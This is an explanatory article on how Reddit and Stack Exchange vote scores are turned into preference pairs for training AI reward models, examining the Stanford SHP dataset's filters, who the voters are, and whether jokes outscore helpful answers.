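# Whose taste Reddit and Stack Exchange votes encode

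## How do votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange become a training signal?

Reddit is a discussion website divided into topic communities called subreddits, each with its own rules and volunteer moderators. Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, and its best known is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Readers on both can vote answers up or down, and both publicly show the running tally next to each answer.

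Developers of AI assistants need examples of people preferring one answer to another, and they usually pay for them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. Researchers can get preferences from votes for free by taking two answers to the same question and treating the higher-scored one as better. Datasets built this way now hold millions of preferences. This method relies on the assumption that the higher-scored answer is more helpful, but readers may also vote for a good joke or an opinion they already hold, and the score doesn't separate those votes from votes for helpfulness.

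### Votes and scores

Every Reddit post or comment starts with one upvote, and all voting is anonymous, according to Reddit's *Form 10-K*, its 2024 annual report. Android Authority's *Reddit karma explained* contrasts Reddit, where readers can only vote up or down, with Facebook, where they can choose "Haha", "Sad" or "Angry". A Reddit reader who laughed at a comment and one whose problem it solved would give it the same upvote. Pew Research Center defines the votes as ways for users to "indicate their opinion" of what they have read, which is broad enough to cover both.

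A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. (Karma is a different number: a user's running total of approval, which Reddit computes from votes by a formula that is not one for one.)

Stack Exchange also subtracts downvotes from upvotes, but it puts more conditions on voting. According to Stack Overflow's help text, an upvote marks a post as "interesting, well-researched, and useful", and a downvote marks wrong information, poor research or a failure to communicate. Votes also affect the author's reputation, the points that unlock privileges on the site. Voting was long one of those privileges, requiring 15 points to vote up and 125 to vote down, until Stack Overflow (2025) opened "free votes" to newcomers. When Stack Overflow compared itself with Reddit in *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009), its users had 30 votes a day and lost reputation for voting down, whereas Reddit users could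 downvote without penalty. The company concluded that it had far fewer votes than Reddit and probably a smaller share of downvotes.

Scores determine what later readers see first. Stack Overflow lists answers from the highest score to the lowest, but it used to pin the accepted answer, the one the asker had marked as solving the problem, to the top. In 2021 staff announced on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself, that Stack Overflow would stop doing so. Other sites in the network could choose, and Mathematics and Physics dropped the pin while Code Review and Interpersonal Skills kept it. One commenter objected that the change disregarded what had been useful to the asker. Another agreed that it did, but defended it because an asker's mark was an unreliable signal for everyone else.

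Askers and voters sometimes disagree about which answer is best. Stack Overflow awards a "Populist" badge for the highest-scoring answer to a question when it has more than double the score of an accepted answer that scored above 10. Stack Overflow (2026) counted 21 members who earned the badge that February. The company views these cases favorably because the popular answer sometimes shows another approach and sometimes replaces an outdated solution. That is plausible for software, but it also means that a high score reflects the audience's judgment, which may differ from the asker's.

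Reddit's ordering is less direct. For posts, the "hot" ranking trades votes against age: in mitodl's *Sorting*, a description of Reddit's older open-source code, a post needs ten times the net votes to outrank one that is 12.5 hours younger. For comments, Reddit introduced a ranking called "best" in 2009, which treats the votes so far as a sample and estimates a floor for the true share of upvotes. With p for the observed share of upvotes and n for the number of votes, the floor is

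(p + z²/2n − z·√((p(1 − p) + z²/4n)/n)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is about 1.645 if the floor is to hold with 95% confidence. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes gets a floor of 27%, because one vote is thin evidence. Ten upvotes and one downvote give 68%, and forty upvotes with twenty downvotes give only 56%. So the second comment ranks above the third, although the third has more than twice its score.

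Datasets built on votes generally use the score and ignore the rank. If the contested comment in that example came later than the well-liked one, a researcher who goes by score would label the contested comment the better answer, even though Reddit ranks it lower.

On both sites, votes attract more votes. In *Reasons for voting on questions and answers*, the programmer Jon Skeet (2009) observed that a Stack Overflow answer with a couple of votes gets more readers than one with none, and so collects more votes. Reddit's "best" ranking was meant to give late comments a fair chance. A personal blog post, *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019), argues that it doesn't, because a comment needs about 25 votes before its rank approaches its true value, and a comment near the bottom may never find 25 readers. The blog is a weak source for the size of the problem,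 but the mechanism is simple enough, and anyone who turns scores into preferences has to deal with it.

### From scores to a reward model

A preference pair consists of one question, two answers and a label for the preferred answer. Usually, a paid annotator compares two machine-written answers side by side and picks one, following written instructions. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is better than the alternative but often not correct in any global sense.

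In a pair made from votes, people wrote both answers. Each voter judged one answer at a time, may never have read the other, and had no instructions beyond the site's general guidance. A researcher infers the "choice" between the two answers afterwards, perhaps years later, by comparing their vote totals.

Developers use such pairs to train a reward model. This is usually a language model that they have altered so that it reads a question with an answer and puts out a single number, r. The number has no meaning alone. The difference between two numbers is what predicts a preference:

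P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), converts any difference between the two answers' numbers into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal numbers give 50%, a lead of 1 for answer A gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. During training, the model computes this probability for each pair, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the labelled winner. The penalty is about 0.13 if the model gave the winner 88%, and about 2.13 if it gave the winner 12%. The training procedure then adjusts the model to raise the winner's number relative to the loser's. Over many thousands of pairs, r comes to follow whatever features of the text separate winners from losers.

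The formula doesn't include the reason for a preference. The model can reduce its penalty by giving higher numbers to comments with any trait that is more common among the winners, such as clarity or humor. The label also doesn't record the margin, so a comment that won by one vote counts the same as one that won by a thousand, unless the developer filters or weights the pairs.

In the last step, preference tuning, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the assistant directly to give more probability to the preferred text in each pair and less to the other. Public votes are only one possible source of preference data. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce this data for the most popular assistants, so studying what the votes contain does not establish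 how much of it reaches a given assistant.

### How Stanford turned Reddit scores into pairs

Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky made the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from Reddit. According to Stanford's dataset card, it contains 385,563 pairs of responses from 18 subreddits, and the preferences "are meant to reflect the helpfulness of one response over another". The team intended them for training reward models and automatically evaluating generated text. Stanford NLP's later extension, *SHP-2*, adds data from Stack Exchange and contains 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas, according to a reposted summary.

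The example on the SHP dataset card comes from the subreddit askculinary. A cook with about ten pounds of raspberries has tried tweezers and asks how to take the berries apart down to the individual seeds. One comment suggests Pectinex, an enzyme product, and explains how it works on citrus. The other explains that raspberry stains on a dress fade within weeks. Both are top-level comments, which reply directly to the post, and SHP uses only comments of this kind. The record contains the two texts, their scores and posting times, and a label.

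The dataset includes comment times because of the feedback loop. An early comment gathers votes partly by being early, so a higher score for the earlier of two comments is weak evidence that readers preferred it. The Stanford team therefore kept a pair only if the preferred comment scored higher despite being written later. The card is inconsistent on this point. Its selection rules require the preferred comment to be written "no later than" the other, which is the reverse. But its introduction explains why the preferred comment should come later, and the definition of the field `seconds_difference` confirms this. The field gives the number of seconds between the less preferred comment and the more preferred one that followed it, and it is never negative.

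SHP's rule that the preferred comment must be both later and higher-scoring is a sensible repair, but it can exclude a thread's most popular comment. Suppose a thread has three comments, posted at nine, ten and eleven o'clock, with scores of 50, 10 and 30. The only qualifying pair prefers the eleven o'clock comment to the ten o'clock one. The comment with 50 points appears in no pair because it was posted first. Barring ties in time, the first comment in any thread can appear in SHP only as the less preferred comment. The rule also corrects only for time. A late joke that outscores an early explanation qualifies just as a late correction does, and the team warns that visible scores sway later voters.

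Other filters narrow the material further:

- The post must be a text post from before 2023, unedited, not marked as adult content, and with a score of at least 10.
- Each comment must have a score of at least 2. Since SHP counts the automatic first point, that means at least one more upvote than downvotes.
- Neither comment may come from a moderator, a deleted user or the person who asked, and the post may not come from a moderator or a deleted user.

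Because of the threshold for comments, both answers in every pair are ones that voters on balance liked. An accurate answer that a community voted down is excluded even as the losing answer, so SHP contains no direct record of what these communities reject. The evidence is also very weak at the bottom of the permitted range, where a score of 3 against a score of 2 makes a valid pair even though the difference is a single vote. The Stanford team suggests that developers may want to train only on pairs where one score is, for example, at least twice the other, though a 4 against a 2 would still pass.

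Excluding the asker's comments removes follow-up remarks, which are not answers. But SHP also has no field for whether a comment solved the asker's problem, so researchers cannot use the data to check votes against the asker's judgment, as they can with the accepted mark on Stack Exchange.

### Which communities supply the pairs

The team chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers where posts usually asked a question, readers valued responses for their helpfulness, and answers needed some objective basis beyond personal experience. These are the researchers' judgments about each community, and the card describes no test of whether voters behaved that way. Within each subreddit, the team started with the 1,000 top-scoring posts of all time, because Reddit makes it hard to reach others, and then searched for similar posts until they had up to 7,500. The questions, too, are therefore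 mostly ones that were already popular or that resemble popular ones.

The 18 communities contribute very unequally. The shares below follow from the pair counts in the card.

| Subreddit | Pairs | Share of SHP |
|---|---:|---:|
| askengineers | 62,888 | 16.3% |
| askculinary | 50,367 | 13.1% |
| askbaking | 47,647 | 12.4% |
| changemyview | 41,646 | 10.8% |
| askacademia | 35,253 | 9.1% |
| asksciencefiction | 32,945 | 8.5% |
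| legaladvice | 23,287 | 6.0% |
| explainlikeimfive | 21,676 | 5.6% |
| askscience | 15,192 | 3.9% |
| askphilosophy | 11,592 | 3.0% |
| askhr | 9,331 | 2.4% |
| askphysics | 8,360 | 2.2% |
| askdocs | 7,219 | 1.9% |
| askanthropology | 4,381 | 1.1% |
| askvet | 3,694 | 1.0% |
| askhistorians | 3,541 | 0.9% |
| askcarguys | 3,503 | 0.9% |
| asksocialscience | 3,041 | 0.8% |

The two cooking communities supply about a quarter of all pairs, nearly fourteen times as many as askdocs, where people ask medical questions. Together, the cooking communities, engineers and changemyview, where posters state an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, account for more than half of the dataset. Another 8.5% comes from asksciencefiction, which covers fictional worlds. A reward model trained on the whole set learns one function r for all of these communities, though it is hard to see what helpful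 answers about a failed sponge cake, a tenancy dispute and a starship have in common.

The imbalance arises partly because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of comments, which gives busy threads more weight than quiet ones. A thread with four usable comments yields at most 6 pairs, while one with fifty, the most the team collected from any post, could in principle yield 1,225. Stanford's card warns that the preferred answer need not be the more factual one. It lists askhistorians, which supplies fewer than 1% of the pairs, as an exception because its moderators are strict and answers there are expected to include citations.

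A label in SHP reflects the taste of the people who happened to vote on the answers that survived moderation and filtering, in communities that four researchers picked. Whether that taste is a fair stand-in for helpfulness depends first on who voted, and according to the dataset card, Reddit's users do not represent the wider population.

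## Who casts the votes?

Only some of a site's readers decide its scores. Almost anyone can read Reddit or Stack Overflow, but voting requires an account, many account holders rarely vote, and voters are active in only some communities. The label on a preference pair depends only on the people who voted on those two answers. Most published figures describe visitors, and the mix of people can change at each step from visiting to voting.

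### Reddit's visitors

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,511 American adults between January and June 2026, 25% said they "ever use" Reddit. A moderator who spends all day on the site and someone who lands there from a search twice a year would both say yes, and the question doesn't cover accounts or votes. Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025) described roughly half of adults under 30 as using Reddit "regularly", although Pew had asked whether they ever used it.

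SHP contains only posts from before 2023, so older figures are more relevant to it. The closest in time come from Pew Research Center's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*, an undated table whose totals match Pew's February 2021 survey. The table below compares them with the 2026 results.

| Share of US adults who ever use Reddit | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All adults | 18% | 25% |
| Men | 23% | 27% |
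| Women | 12% | 23% |
| Ages 18–29 | 36% | 40% |
| Ages 30–49 | 22% | 35% |
| Ages 50–64 | 10% | 18% |
| Ages 65 and over | 3% | 6% |
| High school or less | 9% | 12% |
| Some college | 20% | 27% |
| College graduates | 26% | 36% |
| Republicans and leaners | not given | 20% |
| Democrats and leaners | not given | 32% |

The gap between men's and women's Reddit use has narrowed a great deal. Since there are about as many men as women in the adult population, the 2021 rates imply an American audience that was around 65% male, and the 2026 rates imply one that is only a little over half male. Calling Reddit mostly male therefore fits the years in which people voted on SHP's comments better than the present. Some of the change may come from the method, because Pew surveyed by telephone before 2023 and has since added web and mail. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025)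 says it compares results across that switch with caution.

The education gap has changed much less. In both years, college graduates were about three times as likely to use Reddit as people who had not gone beyond high school. Use was also higher among people with higher incomes. In 2026, 36% of adults with incomes of $100,000 or more used the site, compared with 16% of those with incomes below $30,000.

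Pew's surveys also leave out most of Reddit's audience, which lives outside the United States. *Reddit-Aktie bricht ein* (2026), an article on the German finance site finanzen.net, cites company figures for the third quarter of 2026 that put 50.7 million of Reddit's 130.3 million daily users, or 39%, in the United States. Daily users had fallen by 2% in a year in the United States and grown by 24% elsewhere, so the American share a year earlier was about 45%. If that trend goes back further, the voters behind SHP were more American than Reddit's users are now.

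Stanford warns on the SHP dataset card that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. The card cites Pew, but surveys of American adults can support only the claim about men. The warning also concerns Reddit users overall, and Stanford adds that demographic information on individual subreddits is not available. This is a serious gap because SHP draws heavily on both askengineers and askbaking. Those two communities probably have different proportions of men and women, so an average for the whole site might not describe either one.

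### From visiting Reddit to voting

Fewer than half of Reddit's American visitors are signed in on a given day. EMARKETER's *Reddit revenues jump 68%, but US audience growth cools* put the number of signed-in daily users in the United States at 23.1 million in the third quarter of 2025. That number grew by 1% over the following year, according to finanzen.at's *Reddit Earns More From Fewer U.S. Users* (2026), to about 46% of the 50.7 million daily American visitors. The other 54% can see the scores but must sign in to vote.

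Reddit's largest published user counts overstate how many people vote. The company reported 515.2 million weekly users for the third quarter of 2026, but according to IBTimes UK's *Reddit's Estimated Visits Fell 13% in October* (2026), this count includes people who are not signed in. They cannot vote, and they account for most of the recent loss of visitors from search engines. Reddit could therefore lose a good part of its audience this way and still have nearly the same voters.

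*Consumers and Curators* (Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger, 2017) found that about half of the 309 registered Reddit users it studied voted in fewer than 1% of their interactions while signed in. The participants installed a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes. It recorded about 1.8 million interactions between August 2015 and July 2016.

People who used Reddit more also cast more votes, but voting made up hardly any more of their activity. Heavy users therefore have more influence on scores mainly because they are on the site more. Pew counts each visitor once, whereas a person affects Reddit's scores every time they vote. If young men spend more hours on the site than other visitors, they cast a larger share of the votes than the survey suggests. Pew's table doesn't show whether they do, and neither do the browser logs, which contain no demographic information.

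In the study's most quoted result, participants rated 73% of the 41,540 posts they voted on without first opening the content or the comments. Before voting, 31% of voters opened the post less than a fifth of the time, and only about 17% did so at least four-fifths of the time. The team found no correlation between how many votes people cast and how often they voted without reading, though it had expected frequent voters to be more careless.

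It is easy to read too much into this data, which is ten years old. The participants volunteered in response to posts on various subreddits, and the extension worked only in Firefox and Chrome, so it captured nothing they did in a mobile app. The team cautioned that the sample was not meant to represent what Reddit users in general think or like. The extension also recorded clicks but not reading, and readers can get all they need from some headlines.

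More importantly for preference pairs, the 73% figure is for posts, while SHP compares comments. Participants cast about 4.6 votes on comments for every vote on a post, though a few very active people may account for much of that ratio. A reader voting on a comment normally has its text on the screen, so the study gives no reason to think that people choose between answers without seeing them. It doesn't measure whether readers skim a comment or vote on its opening line.

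Votes cast without reading the post affect which questions enter SHP, because the Stanford team selected posts partly by score. If most votes on posts are based on the headline alone, a question with a catchy title had a better chance of being included than one with a dull title, whatever the quality of its answers.

### Stack Exchange's voters

For most of its history, Stack Overflow has had a narrower group of voters than Reddit, partly by design. *Gender Differences in Participation and Reward on Stack Overflow* (May, Wachs and Hannak, 2018) compares an estimated 50 million visitors in March 2018 with fewer than 10 million accounts ever created, many of them inactive. While the site's reputation thresholds applied, account holders also needed 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote.

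The upvote threshold is easy to reach for anyone who answers questions. Under the 2018 rules, a user earned 10 points for each upvote on an answer, 5 for each upvote on a question, and 15 for an accepted answer. Two upvotes on answers, three on questions, or one accepted answer were therefore enough to unlock upvoting. Downvoting required 125 points, or about thirteen upvotes on answers.

These rules excluded people who only read, who made up most of the audience according to the 2018 figures. They also let existing voters choose many of the new ones, because members earned most of their points when other members approved of what they wrote. Someone whose answers didn't suit the community could stay below the threshold indefinitely.

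The old rules excluded some of the people best placed to say whether an answer worked. A beginner who registered, asked one question that nobody voted on, and got a solution could mark that answer as accepted but could not add to its score. The votes came from people with some standing on the site, who may well be better judges of code but didn't have the beginner's problem. This is a weakness in a dataset that is supposed to record how helpful an answer was to the person asking. The free votes of 2025 should let more beginners vote, but earlier votes came from the restricted group.

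Stack Overflow's members were overwhelmingly men. In the site's 2017 survey, 7.6% of participants identified as women. The survey covered only people who chose to respond, so May and colleagues collected all 565,171 accounts with at least 100 reputation points. They used two tools to infer gender from usernames and locations, kept only the users on whom both tools agreed, and compared 10,571 likely women with a random sample of 10,571 likely men. When they checked samples by hand, they agreed with the tools on 96% of the men and 84% of the women. The method excluded users with unrecognizable names, who made up more than half of the original group.

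The men in this sample had cast an average of 170 upvotes and 21.9 downvotes each, and the women 115 and 14.6, so the average man had cast about 48% more votes in total. This is partly because the men's accounts were older, but even after dividing by average account age, the men's rate was about a third higher. Women's share of the votes was therefore lower than their share of the members. If women made up 7.6% of these active users, as they did of the survey's participants, they would have cast only about 5% of the votes. This estimate is rough because it combines two different populations.

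May and colleagues also found that the average woman had 55% of the average man's reputation (942 points against 1,703), largely because men posted about twice as many answers. Men's reputation also rose faster with the number of answers they posted. In their statistical model, 1% more answers was associated with about 0.58% more reputation for men and 0.45% more for women, after allowing for account age, voting activity, profile information and community.

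The gap could come from voters favoring answers with a man's name on them, but it could also come from differences in the quality, speed or difficulty of the answers, none of which the model included. The researchers attributed 89% of the overall difference in logged reputation to measured differences such as the number of answers, and concluded that discrimination was at most a limited cause.

### Who is left on Stack Overflow?

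Stack Overflow has lost much of its activity since 2023, and votes have fallen with it. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave programmers another place to take their questions. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) estimated that ChatGPT had cut posting on Stack Overflow by 15.6%, based on a comparison with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and two mathematics sites, where ChatGPT was expected to be a weaker substitute. The average number of upvotes and downvotes that a post received in its first five weeks stayed about the same, so fewer posts meant fewer votes overall.

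Direct counts also show a decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?* discusses an analysis by Ayhan Fuat Çelik, a machine learning engineer, who used data that Stack Overflow shares with members above 25,000 reputation points. He found that votes, questions, visits and page views had all fallen. He estimated that the site had lost half its traffic, but the loss was 35% after correcting for a change in Google's measuring tool that he had not accounted for.

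The number of new questions has since fallen much further. According to Futurism's *Stack Underflow*, Stack Overflow received about 100,000 questions a month at the start of 2023 and 3,607 in December 2025, a drop of 96%. If new posts still attracted as many votes each as in early 2023, votes on new posts would have fallen by a similar proportion. But neither vote analysis extends that far, and old answers can still collect votes from people who find them through a search.

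The people who remain are probably not a random sample of earlier users. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research in which the decline was steepest among newer users with few ties to the community, while experienced contributors stayed. The paper raises the concern that the active population it studies may become "an increasingly expert and unrepresentative slice". Fewer new people are joining, too. *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) found that monthly registrations, previously higher, stayed below 200,000 from June 2023 to the end of its data.

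These findings are about people who post and register, but it seems safe to extend them to voters because posting was the main way to earn the right to vote under the old thresholds. Newer votes would then increasingly reflect what experienced members think of answers to hard questions. That could make them a better guide to technical correctness but a worse guide to what beginners find clear. Datasets from before 2023 avoid this problem, but adding newer votes to them would mix the judgments of two rather different groups of voters.

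### When do skewed voters produce skewed votes?

It doesn't follow from any of this that the votes themselves are skewed. A mostly male electorate gives the same result as a balanced one if men and women like the same answers. Suppose that a share m of the voters are men, that a fraction a of the men prefer answer A to answer B, and that a fraction b of the women do. Then

share preferring A = m·a + (1 − m)·b

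If men and women prefer A at the same rate, the mix of men and women voting makes no difference. Now suppose that 60% of men and 40% of women prefer A. An electorate with equal numbers of men and women splits evenly. One that is 65% male, like Reddit's American audience in 2021, prefers A by 53% to 47%. The skew moves the result by three percentage points, a small shift given the fairly large difference in taste.

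Since a label ignores the margin, it can magnify a shift like this by turning a tie into a win for A. On the other hand, if a balanced electorate would have preferred A by 70% to 30%, a few points either way leave the label as it was. Skewed voters therefore matter most in close contests, which SHP's rules allow. (Real voting is messier than the formula, since readers vote on each comment separately and can see its score.)

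How far tastes differ surely depends on the subject, and political argument is the obvious case where they differ a lot. At the 2026 rates, if the population had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, about 62% of the partisans in Reddit's American audience would be Democrats. If, to take invented figures, 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans preferred one side's argument, these partisans would favor it by 57% to 43%, while an audience with equal numbers from each party would split evenly. A gap that large between the parties is easy to imagine in a changemyview thread on taxes, but hard to imagine when the question is why a sponge cake collapsed.

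The Stack Overflow data allows a small test of whether men and women vote differently. In May and colleagues' sample, men cast more votes than women, but the share of downvotes was nearly the same, at 11.4% for the average man and 11.3% for the average woman. The researchers didn't record which answers received the votes, so men and women could still have liked different answers.

Some evidence suggests that the same page affects men and women differently. May and colleagues cite work by Ford, Harkins and Parnin, who found that women were more likely to engage with a Stack Overflow post if they saw other women in the conversation. Engagement affects who is present to vote, though it doesn't show which answers they prefer. A thread full of men may put off some women who would otherwise have voted, which would make its voters more male than the site's membership.

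Differences between communities are easier to find than differences between the sexes. In the same Stack Overflow sample, the share of downvotes ranged from 4.2% among users of Ruby and Rails to 7.4% among users of PHP, another programming language. On Reddit, the Stanford team warns that a model trained on preferences from one subreddit poorly predicts those of an unrelated one, as with askculinary and askcarguys. Some of that failure must come from the subject matter, since training on cooking posts gives a model little information about cars. To separate taste from subject, researchers would have to show the same answers to voters from both communities.

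## Do jokes and entertainment beat useful answers?

When someone asks for help and a joke outscores a reply that would have solved the problem, a dataset like SHP can record the joke as the more helpful answer. Votes for jokes cause no trouble on a forum for jokes, where the funniest post is supposed to win, and they do little harm in general discussion, where nobody has asked for help.

Much of the research on humor and votes uses joke forums, and none of SHP's 18 communities is one. These studies can show which jokes score well and whose sense of humor the votes reflect, but not whether jokes crowd out useful answers, because people don't go to joke forums for help.

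### How a joke can win with less approval

A comment's score depends on how many people read it as well as on how much they like it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 9,000 people read a one-line joke in a thread where someone has asked for help, and 5% of them upvote it, for 450 votes. Only 1,500 people finish a long answer in the same thread, and 20% of them upvote it, for 300 votes. The joke scores higher even though the answer's readers were four times as likely to upvote what they read.

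The joke has six times as many readers, which outweighs the answer's fourfold lead in approval. The answer would need 2,250 readers to match the joke's score. SHP doesn't record how many people read each comment, so researchers can't use it to correct for the difference in readership. Reddit's "best" ranking doesn't correct for it either, since it doesn't count people who read a comment without voting. A paid annotator who compares the two comments has to read both, which removes the joke's advantage in readership.

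Downvotes could reverse the result. If 2% of the joke's readers downvoted it, it would lose 180 points and end on 270, behind the answer. The example therefore assumes that most people who came for an answer don't downvote the joke.

SHP's timing rule also offers some protection against jokes, because a joke can beat an answer only if it was posted later. A one-line joke takes seconds to write, so it will often appear before a long answer.

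### Which jokes get votes?

Voters on r/ProgrammerHumor, a subreddit for jokes about software, seem to favor what they can take in quickly. *What Makes Programmers Laugh?* (Kuutila, Rantala and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 139,718 posts from 2014 to 2022. Picture posts scored much higher than text posts. In the team's statistical model, the gap between the two formats was more than twice the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of 23 topics. Posts with longer titles and texts also scored lower. This fits the readership example, though the pictures may have been funnier, and the study covers posts rather than comments.

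Two of the researchers also sorted 800 random posts by three traditional theories of humor. According to these theories, people laugh at someone or something they feel superior to (superiority), at a clash between what they expected and what they got (incongruity), or because laughter releases tension (relief). Posts that combined superiority with incongruity scored highest (a coefficient of 0.53), followed by incongruity alone (0.42), superiority alone (0.34) and relief alone (0.23).

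These coefficients compare each kind of joke with posts that the labelers took for spam or didn't understand, so they mostly show that recognizable jokes beat those posts. The standard errors, between 0.11 and 0.15, are also too large to rank the kinds of humor with confidence. Posts that required programming knowledge did about as well as those that didn't.

Scores on the forum are very hard to predict. The labels explained only 3.3% of the variation in scores. Topic, timing, length and format together explained 8.1%, and the individual words in the posts explained 10%. This is partly because the theories are vague, and the two labelers often disagreed about which one applied. Kuutila and colleagues also blame the tendency of early votes to attract later ones. The median post scored 73 while the mean was 973, so a small number of posts got most of the votes.

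Reposts are the best evidence that a score reflects more than funniness. Users submitted some images repeatedly, and a few early copies scored high while many later ones scored 0. The joke was the same each time, so the difference must have come from novelty, timing or luck. If identical jokes can score that differently, the higher-scored of two different jokes isn't reliably the funnier one.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, found a clearer pattern on r/Jokes, partly because their task was easier. They wanted to know how much of the voters' preference people can put into words. They merged reposts, grouped jokes of similar length, format and topic, and kept only the top and bottom quarters of each group by score.

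The team compared two predictors of votes on jokes. One used only a language model's or program's judgments of how well each joke met a set of written criteria. The other could also learn directly from the text of the jokes and their votes. The first recovered about 85% of the signal that the second did, compared with only 57% for stories on r/WritingPrompts. Voters' taste in jokes was therefore easier to describe than their taste in fiction, although the team had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to articulate.

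The 85% is a share of the fuller predictor's improvement over guessing, not the share of joke votes that can be predicted. The team measures prediction by how often a model ranks a random high-scoring joke above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 50%. If the fuller predictor got 70% right, for example, the written criteria would get 67%. The two strongest single criteria each got about 61% right. One was misdirection followed by a reveal, a familiar comic technique. The other was "virality/shareability", which is close to a prediction of the joke's popularity. A language model trained on many copies of a famous joke might recognize it as popular without judging it.

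The 85% figure also applies only to long jokes. Spangher and colleagues computed it on a sample of 5,000 jokes of at least 200 characters, while the average joke in their full collection had 147. The sample therefore largely excludes one-liners, the jokes most likely to appear under someone's question.

Even so, the result suggests that a reward model could learn what makes a joke popular, because much of it consists of describable features of the text. The team also found that the top comments on r/Jokes tend to be more jokes, rather than explanations of why the original is funny. Visitors to a joke forum presumably want that, but the same habit in a question forum would fill the top of the thread with entertainment.

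### Whose sense of humor do the votes record?

In *Humor Detection*, Weller and Seppi (2019) began collecting r/Jokes data that several later studies build on. They gathered new jokes every hour in March and April 2019 and kept updating the scores. Using a cutoff of 200 upvotes, they labelled 2,025 of almost 16,000 jokes as funny. These include a pun that scored 276, about a man who dreams he is a muffler and wakes up exhausted. They also include a joke that scored 28,315, in which a niece tells her uncle to use her phone instead of a newspaper and he uses the phone to squash a spider.

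The same researchers later released a larger dataset of over 550,000 jokes from 11 years. According to *Jokes Aside* (2026), they consider votes an imperfect but useful approximation, since a joke with a few upvotes is probably less amusing to most users than one with 10,000. This is reasonable for gaps that large, but it does little to justify treating a joke with 210 upvotes as funny and one with 190 as not funny.

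It also leaves open whether people outside Reddit would agree. Weller and Seppi tested this by paying 199 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to say whether they found the jokes humorous. On a test set split evenly between jokes labeled "funny" and "not funny", where guessing would give 50%, the majority opinion matched Reddit's label 66.3% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a language model trained on the labels. Weller and Seppi suggest that their model had learned the particular humor of r/Jokes.

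Agreement with Reddit's taste seems to be only part of the explanation. When people saw just the setup of a joke, their guesses were no better than chance, at 49.3%. The model still got 66.1% right, about as well as people did with the whole joke. Since a setup usually isn't funny yet, the model had probably found other features that go with high scores, such as subject or phrasing. A reward model trained on votes could also learn to use such features.

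Some popular jokes depend on a Reddit audience. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) drew on the most upvoted jokes from r/Jokes about real people and events, but excluded those that worked only if the reader knew they came from Reddit.

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) tested more directly whether a taste learned from Reddit carries over to other audiences. Their paper, *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, describes an entry in a competition where people judged jokes written by software. They trained models on three sets of choices between two jokes, which came from Reddit votes in Weller and Seppi's data, paid assessors, and Humor Arena, a website where visitors compare jokes written by language models.

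For each pair, a language model described how the two jokes differed. The researchers condensed these descriptions into 17 features, such as dark humor, exaggeration and wordplay, and trained a simple model to predict the winner based on which joke had more of each feature. The table shows how often each model picked the joke the audience preferred, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit votes | Tested on paid assessors | Tested on Humor Arena |
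|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Paid assessors | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit votes was very good at predicting Reddit votes and almost useless for the other two audiences. By contrast, the model trained on paid assessors predicted Reddit's choices 72% of the time, better than it predicted the assessors' own. Reddit voters therefore seem to reward some qualities that other people also find funny. Tikhonov and Ivanov mention a clear punchline and subverted expectations as features that mattered in all three datasets. But the model trained only on Reddit must have relied heavily on cues that predict votes only there.

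Some of those cues may have little to do with what people find funny. The researchers warn that votes also reflect visibility and timing, so they treat Reddit's labels as noisy. Humor Arena also contains machine-written one-liners, so a model trained on Reddit may fail there because the jokes are unfamiliar rather than because the audience has different tastes. To isolate the audience's effect, researchers would need several groups to judge the same jokes, as Weller and Seppi did with their paid raters.

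Tikhonov and Ivanov chose jokes for the competition's judges using the Humor Arena preferences, the best guide they had. Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. They didn't enter a version that used Reddit votes, so we can't tell from the result how much worse it would have done.

### Jokes in discussions and under questions

Outside joke forums, the reward for humor varies by community and over time. In *ValueScope*, Park, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 13 subreddits on gender, politics, science and finance. For each subreddit, they trained a model to predict a comment's score from its text, the post's title and the time. Given two real comments, these models picked the higher-scored one about 74% of the time. The researchers then had a language model rewrite real comments in tones from serious to humorous while keeping their content, and used the score-prediction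 models to estimate each version's score.

In r/republican and r/democrats, the estimated preference for humor rose steeply around the 2020 presidential election and then declined until 2023. In 2021, dissatisfied members of r/wallstreetbets, a forum for risky stock trading, founded a more serious spinoff. The original forum's preference for humor then grew further. A dataset that pools votes from several years can therefore mix different attitudes to jokes, even within one community.

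Of the subreddits named in the study, r/askscience is the most relevant to requests for help, and SHP includes it. Park and colleagues found that the community prefers serious comments, which is consistent with its rule against memes and jokes. This is evidence against any general claim that jokes beat answers on Reddit. But r/askscience is strict, so the result may not apply to a cooking or car forum that tolerates jokes.

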